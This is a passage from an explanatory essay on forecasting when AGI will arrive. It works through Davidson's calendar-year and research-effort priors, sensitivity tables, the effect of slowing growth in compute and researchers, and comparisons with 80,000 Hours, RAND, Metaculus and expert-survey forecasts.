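On the path with 4.3% growth from 2027, the yearly probability drops slightly below the calendar-year figure around 2050. The field still completes more trials a year than a typical field at that point, but it has accumulated more failures from the years of rapid growth.

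### Davidson's forecasts beyond 2036

Davidson's own long-run forecast assumes 11% growth to 2036 and about 4% after that. His overall estimate rises from 8% by the end of 2036 to 20% by 2100. If AGI has not already arrived, the chance of it arriving in a given year averages about 0.5% up to 2036 and about 0.2% afterwards.

The workforce explains only part of that drop. He also assumes that spending on computation for the largest AI system rises to $1 billion by 2036 and then stays constant, which slows the computation version of the prior. Finally, he starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, which rises with each year without AGI.

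In an appendix, he extends the priors much further into the future to check how much probability they leave for AGI taking a very long time to arrive. For the effort-based prior, he assumes the workforce grows for 150 years, until roughly 2100, and then stays constant. The table shows some of his results.

| Years of effort | No AGI yet: calendar-year prior | No AGI yet: effort-based, 4.3% growth for 150 years | No AGI yet: effort-based, 12.9% growth for 150 years |
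|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 67% | 40% |
| 300 | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 56% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 51% | 32% |

In the last column, AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in the first 150 years. If it hasn't arrived by then, its chance of arriving in the next 150 years is only about one in eight (1 − 35/40). Once the workforce is constant, each doubling of total research effort takes twice as long as the last. The chance falls because the field completes very few doublings, not because AGI has become harder.

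Davidson regards the long tail as an advantage because some people may think 3% is too low a chance of still having no AGI after 10,000 years, though he says he has no strong intuitions about such numbers. He includes the last column only to illustrate the pattern, because the growth it assumes is impossible. Ten researchers in 1956 would become about 800 million after 150 years of growth at 12.9% a year.

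### The case for AGI arriving before the slowdown

In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd argues against assuming that AGI is about as likely to arrive in the next five years as in the five after that, just because nobody knows when it will come. That assumption is close to the calendar-year prior. The careers charity 80,000 Hours first published the piece in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026.

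He argues that AI improves through more computing and better algorithms, and that developers are most likely to reach a powerful new system while both are advancing fastest. The computing available for AI roughly triples every year, and the research workforce is also growing quickly. Neither can keep growing that fast much beyond 2030. If AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived by some point between 2028 and 2032, he expects the yearly probability of its arrival to drop substantially.

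The effort-based prior supports the direction of this argument, but not a large drop in the yearly probability. If growth falls from 11% to 4.3% at the end of 2030, AGI has a 4.6% chance of arriving in the ten years to 2036 and, if it has not arrived by then, a 3.2% chance in the following ten years. With no slowdown, the two figures are 5.0% and 4.7%.

A larger drop requires faster growth beforehand. After growth stops, the yearly number of trials halves in the time it takes cumulative research effort to double, which is shorter if the field had been growing quickly. After 11% yearly growth, this takes 9.6 years. 80,000 Hours suggests that the workforce may need to double every one to three years to keep progress constant, which is growth of 26% to 100% a year. If such a workforce stopped growing, its yearly trials would halve in about one and a half to four years.

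The size of the drop depends on whose work the forecaster counts. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and that the number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years. A forecaster who thinks a few leading laboratories will determine when AGI arrives could reasonably use growth rates like these. But many of the laboratories' recruits were already doing AI research elsewhere, so the laboratories' growth overstates the growth of the field. Their headcounts also include sales staff, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to say who is advancing AI's capabilities.

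The article's odds imply that the yearly probability would fall fairly gently at first and drop steeply only after 2035. It puts very roughly 40% on a fast scenario, in which AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, and 30% on a medium one, in which progress starts to slow after 2029 but such AI still arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% includes a wait of decades. If "the next few years" means up to the end of 2029, the fast scenario implies a yearly probability of about 15%. If such AI has not arrived by then, the medium scenario implies about 11% a year from 2030 to 2035.

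These odds are far higher than any in Davidson's prior because they take into account what current AI systems can do, which he deliberately leaves out. According to the article, they can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, and not all of them refer to AGI in his sense. Still, they show why a slowdown need not make AGI very unlikely in the following years. A forecaster who believes in 2029 that AGI is already close will expect the next doubling to be much more likely to produce it than earlier ones were, which can make up for the doubling taking longer.

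### Researchers, computing or both

80,000 Hours relies on both inputs but expects their growth to slow at different times. Growth in computing could slow after 2028, mainly because of limits on making chips. The research workforce can probably keep growing at its current rate until the end of the decade, but its growth will start to slow in the early 2030s unless AI systems can replace researchers by then. If growth in both slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

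Most other forecasts of a slowdown are based on computing alone. Epoch AI's *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* predicts that computing growth will slow soon, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns on one before they pay for the next. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, also projects that computing growth will slow gradually.

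Toby Ord has a similar concern about the cost of computing. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he predicts appreciable slowing from 2027. He adds that some measures may not show it, because developers can keep raising some test scores by paying for models to compute for longer on each task, even if the cost is rising extremely fast.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in computing would affect the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The main model treats computing as the bottleneck and leaves out research labour, partly to keep the mathematics simple. An appendix adds a term for human researchers. The main model assumes that a shortage of labour, human or artificial, does not limit progress, so it would stop working if AI systems began to improve their own software quickly without more computing.

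A slowdown in computing would affect Davidson's numbers more sharply than a slowdown in hiring. In his computation version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. If that amount triples every year, the field completes about 110 trials a year. If its growth slows to 50% a year, the rate that 80,000 Hours thinks possible for AI computing as a whole from 2029, the number immediately falls to about 41. After a slowdown in hiring, by contrast, the large existing workforce would maintain the old pace for a few years.

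If the record stopped rising, there would be no trials and the yearly probability would be zero. That is too low, since researchers could still find a better way to use a system of the same size. Davidson says that he would ideally count all the computation that AI research has used, but that this is harder to measure and forecast.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues, in reply to Ord, that even if investment in AI stayed constant as a share of the economy, each year better algorithms would still make computing about three times as effective and hardware would improve by a factor of 1.4. Together these would increase effective computing tenfold about every 1.6 years, so capabilities could continue to grow very quickly.

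The reply is weaker if the threefold improvement in algorithms itself depends on growing inputs. 80,000 Hours argues that it does, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Constant progress then needs ever more researchers, who need computing to test their ideas. On this view, a slowdown in computing would also slow the improvement in algorithms, although some of it would continue. The forecast depends more on how much would continue than on the exact year chip supply tightens, and none of these sources gives a firm answer on how much that would be.

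### An uncertain date, and growth that depends on progress

Nobody knows when the slowdown will come. 80,000 Hours gives a range of several years, and says companies might overcome the limits on chips and electricity if AI were earning trillions of dollars. In recent years, researchers have found a new way to improve AI every year or two, often just as the gains from an earlier one seemed to be running out.

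Because no one knows precisely when growth will slow, a forecast should show the yearly probability falling gradually rather than dropping sharply in 2030. Someone who gives equal odds to a slowdown at the end of 2030 and to 11% growth throughout should put the yearly probability for 2040 at about 0.41%, halfway between the two paths.

A deeper difficulty is that growth depends partly on how well the research is going. Investors pay for larger projects when earlier ones succeed, and students and programmers move into a field that looks promising. On computing, Davidson thinks a company would spend $100 billion on one system only if earlier spending had produced promising and profitable results. Fast growth in the number of researchers is also evidence that earlier research made good progress. Davidson lists this as a drawback of his ways of counting research effort, none of which takes it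 into account.

Growth after 2030 would itself be evidence about how likely each doubling is to lead to AGI. Continued growth of 11% would probably mean that AI had kept improving and earning money, so the probability per doubling might be higher than the prior's 3.4%. If growth stopped because the results had disappointed investors, the probability per doubling would be lower, and the yearly probability would fall faster than the first table shows.

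The cause of a slowdown therefore matters as much as its size. If hiring slowed because universities could not train people fast enough, the slowdown would be little evidence of how close AGI was. But if laboratories stopped hiring because AI systems were doing the work, the falling probabilities would be misleading, because the table includes only human researchers.

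## How far the result depends on its assumptions

Davidson's effort-based estimate depends more on the first-trial probability, which he considers highly uncertain, than on any other assumption, including workforce growth. The table gives his estimated probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others at their central values.

| Assumption changed | Central value | New value | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
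|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.9% |
| First-trial probability (per calendar year) | 1/300 | 1/1000 | 3.3% |
| First-trial probability (per calendar year) | 1/300 | 1/100 | 13% |
| Growth of AI research | 11% | 7% | 6.0% |
| Growth of AI research | 11% | 16% | 9.7% |
| Reference growth rate | 4.3% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Virtual successes | 1 | 0.5 | 5.8% |
| Start date | 1956 | 2000 | 10% |
| Initial probability that AGI is impossible | 0% | 20% | 5.7% |

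The first-trial probability has this much influence because it determines the number of imaginary failures. A forecaster who sets it at 1/1000 starts with about 4,230 imaginary failures, compared with 1,265 at 1/300 and about 420 at 1/100. The 671 real failures up to 2020 hardly matter to a forecaster who starts with 4,230 imaginary ones, but they outnumber the imaginary failures of one who starts with 420.

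With the calculation moved to the end of 2026 and growth still at 11% a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.1% if the first-trial probability is 1/1000 and 8.3% if it is 1/100. Changing the growth rate makes less difference: the chance is 3.5% if the field stops growing in 2026 and 6.7% if it grows by 21% a year. Better workforce data would therefore remove only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

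Seventy years of failure to build AGI are also weaker evidence against it than they may seem. After counting every failure up to 2020, a forecaster who started with a probability of 1/50 would still give AGI a 16% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson concludes that an estimate well below 5% must rest mainly on an expectation, formed before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

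### The smaller settings

The reference rate of 8.6% is at the high end of what Bloom and colleagues found for individual research fields. It roughly doubles the number of trials in each imaginary year, so the 299 imaginary failed years contain about 2,480 trials instead of 1,265. (The appendix table with these results carries the heading "4.3%", which is a misprint. Its figures match a reference rate of 8.6%.)

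Growth of 8.6% a year is a lot to assume for a typical field. Davidson's examples of successful technologies took a median of 75 years. Over that time, this rate multiplies a workforce by almost 500, compared with about 23 at 4.3%. AI has grown that much, but AI is supposed to be unusual. Still, the true average for the fields behind the 1/300 figure could easily lie between the two rates, which would put the estimate between 5% and 8%.

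Using half a virtual success makes each real failure count twice as much relative to imaginary failures. Two philosophers who reviewed the report, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, helped Davidson connect this setting to the historical comparisons. AGI loosely resembles several groups of past projects, and the projects within each group vary a lot, which is a reason to use fewer virtual successes. A forecaster should use more if AGI closely resembled one group whose projects were all about equally hard, because its difficulty would then be easier to judge with confidence. The table slightly overstates the effect, because switching to half a virtual success should also involve raising the first-trial probability a little to keep the same odds of success in the first century.

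A start date of 2000 removes 44 years of failures, which matters more when the first-trial probability is higher. Under the effort-based prior, the later start raises the estimate from 3.3% to 3.6% if the first-trial probability is 1/1000, but from 13% to 21% if it is 1/100. If the workforce also grows by 16% a year, the 21% estimate rises to 25%, the highest that Davidson reports for this prior.

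The argument for a start date of 2000 is that earlier researchers could not afford enough computing power to match a brain, so their failures are weak evidence about later attempts. But this relies on an estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which the prior is meant to leave out. Much earlier start dates hardly affect the effort-based prior, because there were no AI researchers before about 1940 and so very few trials. Davidson takes both the late start date and half a virtual success somewhat seriously. Their effects roughly cancel, and he leaves his central estimate at 8%.

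The last row of the table allows for the possibility that no amount of research will produce AGI. The failures up to 2020 raise the probability of this from 20% to 28%. The remaining 72% multiplied by 7.9% gives 5.7%.

### How failure changes the weights

The probability of AGI is 4.2% when the prior is based on calendar years and 7.9% when it is based on research effort, so this choice matters about as much as the choice of reference rate. As calculated earlier, a forecaster who starts with equal weight on both priors should have only 44% on the effort-based one by 2020, because it gave a higher probability that AGI would have arrived by then, and AGI had not.

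The higher the probability a prior assigned to success, the more weight it loses when success doesn't come. With research effort growing 21% a year, the weight on the effort-based prior drops to 38%. If failures count only from 2000, the weight drops less, to 48%, because fewer years of failure count against the prior.

The same rule applies to someone who is unsure of the first-trial probability. Suppose she starts with equal weights on effort-based priors with first-trial probabilities of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100. By 2020 the weights have become about 45%, 34% and 20%, and her estimate for 2036 is 7.0%, compared with 8.2% had she kept the weights equal. The failure to develop AGI by 2020 therefore makes high first-trial probabilities less believable but doesn't rule them out, since even 1/100 implied a 38% chance of no AGI by then.

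Davidson at first thought that changing the weights was optional, but he changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose one theory gives each press of a button a 50% chance of making a sound, and another says that the button never makes one. Someone who always gives each theory 50% will put the chance of a sound at 25% for every press, which makes it 58% for at least one sound in three presses. But if there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, the chance of hearing one cannot be above 50%.

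### Other ways to count effort

Davidson considered two other definitions of a trial based on researcher-years. In one, every researcher-year is a trial. In the other, the number of trials in a year depends on the logarithm of that year's headcount. Counting up from a single researcher, each 1% increase in headcount adds one trial, so the 10 researchers of 1956 produce about 231 trials a year and the 22,400 of 2019 produce about 1,007. The 2019 workforce therefore counts for a little over four times as much as the 1956 workforce, although it was more than two thousand times as large.

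To compare these with a 1% increase in cumulative effort, suppose that a forecaster in 1956 expects AI research to grow by 11% a year and gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years. The table shows new calculations of what each trial then implies. No field could grow at 11% a year for several centuries, so the later dates only show the shape of each forecast.

| Trial | Chance of AGI, 2021–2036 | Years until chance reaches 50% | Years until chance reaches 75% |
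|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | 3.2% | 111 | 121 |
| 1% more researchers within a year | 5.7% | 187 | 339 |
| 1% more cumulative effort | 4.2% | 300 | 900 |

(The last row gives 4.2%, not 7.9%, because this forecaster chose the 25% for AI itself, knowing how fast it would grow. In the main calculation, the 25% applies to a typical field, and AI gets a higher figure for growing faster.)

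If each researcher-year counts as a trial, the probability of AGI rises from 25% in 2056 to 75% in 2077. Davidson objects to this kind of precision as unjustified. The probability rises this quickly because the field keeps growing, and its researchers do more work in those two decades than in its whole previous history.

This trial also fits badly with Jones's equation. If each 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, researcher-years are equally likely to produce it only when the exponent φ is exactly 1, because a given number of researchers then always raises the level of technology by the same percentage. Davidson knows of no evidence that φ is 1. If equal absolute improvements had equal chances instead, each successive 1% improvement would be more likely to produce AGI than the last, and he doubts that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent in that way.

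He finds the results of the within-year trial plausible, but the trial has no simple connection to the equation. It accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work in the same year, but not for the possibility that earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. A field with a constant 10,000 researchers would complete the same number of trials every year. The yearly probability would then fall only because failures accumulate, and much more slowly than it does when a trial is a 1% increase in cumulative effort. A hiring slowdown in the 2030s therefore matters less to a forecast that uses the within-year trial.

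### Whether research is a series of attempts

The obvious objection to the method is that inventions don't come from repeated attempts with the same chance of success. No number of inventors in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, because they had neither the theory nor the materials. Later inventors had both, and someone testing one filament after another had a roughly constant chance of success per attempt, but that was only the last stage of a long process. For most of an invention's history, the chance of immediate success is close to zero.

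Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and discusses it most fully in his reply to the reviewers Hájek and Strasser. His main answer is a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. In this model, the yearly probability of AGI starts near zero, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines.

He sets the difficulty so that AGI still has about a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years. In the version that counts calendar years, the probability of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 4.2% if AGI requires one achievement, 5.4% if it requires two and 6.9% if it requires a hundred. The probability rises with the number of achievements because success in the early decades becomes nearly impossible, so almost all of the 25% falls in later years. If AGI instead requires ten steps in a fixed order, the yearly probability is lower than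 in the simple model for about 50 years, then stays within a factor of about two of it.

The result depends on not knowing how many steps remain. The model with a hundred achievements assumes only that at least one is missing in 2020, so the last one might be close. If a forecaster is sure that several are missing, the probability is much lower. In one of Davidson's examples, each missing achievement has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, as under Laplace's rule. If three are missing and they are independent, the chance of all three arriving by then is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

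The model also makes the strong assumption that the problems are independent, so someone who had watched researchers quickly solve 997 out of 1,000 would learn nothing about the last three. In practice, the same improvement in AI often helps with many tasks at once.

The objection therefore shows that the chance is not literally constant, but on its own it changes the 2036 estimate by less than a factor of two. A larger change requires knowing which abilities AI systems still lack and how closely those abilities are related, and the prior excludes such knowledge. Davidson expects other reasonable probability distributions to stay within the same factor of two, but he lists about a dozen that he did not test and admits that his argument is not conclusive.

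### What counts as the first trial

Some critics say that a "first trial" has no clear meaning for AGI. Research on thinking machines has no definite start date, and nobody can say what would count as a single attempt at AGI.

The size of a trial matters little if the first-trial probability changes to match. Davidson describes trials as 1% increases but uses 0.01% increases in his calculations. A forecaster can also state the assumption without mentioning trials, by saying that an ambitious project in a typical field has a 25% chance of success in its first century. This is equivalent to a first-trial probability of 1/300, and historical cases can count as evidence for or against it.

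The amount of relevant work done before 1956 is uncertain, and it matters because percentage increases depend on the starting total. Steady growth implies about 96 researcher-years of earlier work. If the true figure was ten times as high, for example because early work in logic and computing should count, cumulative effort has doubled fewer times since 1956 and the field has had fewer failures. That raises the 2036 estimate from 8.0% to 8.9%, a small change compared with the effect of the first-trial probability.

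### More people cannot always save time

Adding researchers cannot fully make up for a lack of time. Some experiments take months no matter how many people work on them, and some ideas occur only to researchers who have had time to absorb earlier ones.

Davidson's partial answer is that his results would not change if he allowed for the fact that researchers who work at the same time may duplicate or obstruct each other's work. This can be done by replacing the number of researchers, L, in Jones's equation with L^v, where v is between 0 and 1. If v is 0.5, for example, useful effort grows by about 5.4% a year instead of 11% in AI, and by about 2.1% instead of 4.3% in a typical field, so AI still completes about 2.5 times as many trials a year as a typical field.

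This works for crowding as long as growth is steady, but it doesn't help with steps that take a fixed amount of time. If those steps are the main obstacle, calendar years are the better measure. Nobody knows how much of the remaining work consists of such steps, which is part of the reason to give the calendar-year prior substantial weight.

### Fast growth as evidence

Davidson's effort trials leave out fast hiring as evidence of earlier progress, and including it would raise the estimate. If the growth of the field justified doubling the first-trial probability to 1/150, the probability of AGI by 2036 would rise from 8.0% to 11.4%.

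Companies hire AI researchers to make products that earn money long before AGI exists, so a boom in research may show only that useful AI is profitable, not that AGI is near. Raising the first-trial probability somewhat because of a boom is reasonable, but doubling it seems too much.

The choice of 1/300 may also contain a bias in the opposite direction to the possible double counting of growth. Anyone who picks a first-trial probability today knows that research since 1956 has not produced AGI. This may lead them to pick a lower number, and the formula then counts the same failures again. Neither bias is easy to measure.

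### How the prior compares with current forecasts

Forecasts based on evidence about AI systems give much earlier dates for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the main forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models of computing growth now have central estimates in the 2030s. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the text. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI has fallen from about 50 years to about five years as of 2025.

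AI researchers were more cautious in a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The 2023 responses do not reflect what the researchers have since learned from newer systems.

With Davidson's settings and his assumption of 11% growth to 2036 and 4% afterwards, the effort-based prior gives AGI about a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2047 if it has not arrived by the end of 2026. Raising that chance to 50% means raising the odds from about 1:10 to 1:1. By Bayes' theorem, what we know about AI systems would have to be about ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2047 as if it does not. That factor is about 6 if the first-trial probability is 1/100 and about 25 if it is 1/1000. A forecast of 50% by 2036 requires a factor of 19 under the central settings.

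These factors are large but not absurd. Someone in the isolated position Davidson describes would not know whether AI systems in 2026 could write software or barely play draughts. Learning which was true should change the estimate a lot. A prior that leaves out capabilities is lower mainly because it also has to cover the many cases in which seventy years of research had led almost nowhere.

The gap between the effort-based estimate and other forecasts has also widened, because the prior is updated only for years without AGI, while other forecasts can also change with progress in AI. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, the effort-based estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 5.0%, mostly because less time remained. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and computing models all moved towards earlier dates over roughly the same period.

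Davidson had already noted in 2021 that expert surveys and Cotra's model gave somewhat higher probabilities of AGI in the coming decades than his report did. A participant in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalls that Cotra's report had a median of about 30 years and that Davidson's was significantly longer.

Different definitions account for part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues mainly use "AGI" for systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans, which is an easier target than doing virtually every cognitive task at no greater cost. The survey's target, machines that outperform humans at every task, is harder. Its median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the technology, was 2116, 69 years later than for that target. Rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15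 years even when the definition stays the same. Davidson's prior, by contrast, can't distinguish between slightly easier and slightly harder versions of AGI, because his historical comparisons are too rough.

Agreement between the newer forecasts is some evidence that they are right, but they are less independent than the number of methods suggests, because forecasters see the same AI systems and read each other's work. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so nobody can check how accurate these methods are. Many of the tests forecasters use to track progress become too easy within two years, and some test questions end up in the models' training data. Sarma and colleagues also find that better information does not remove the disagreement, since people with similar training at the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data about when AGI will arrive.
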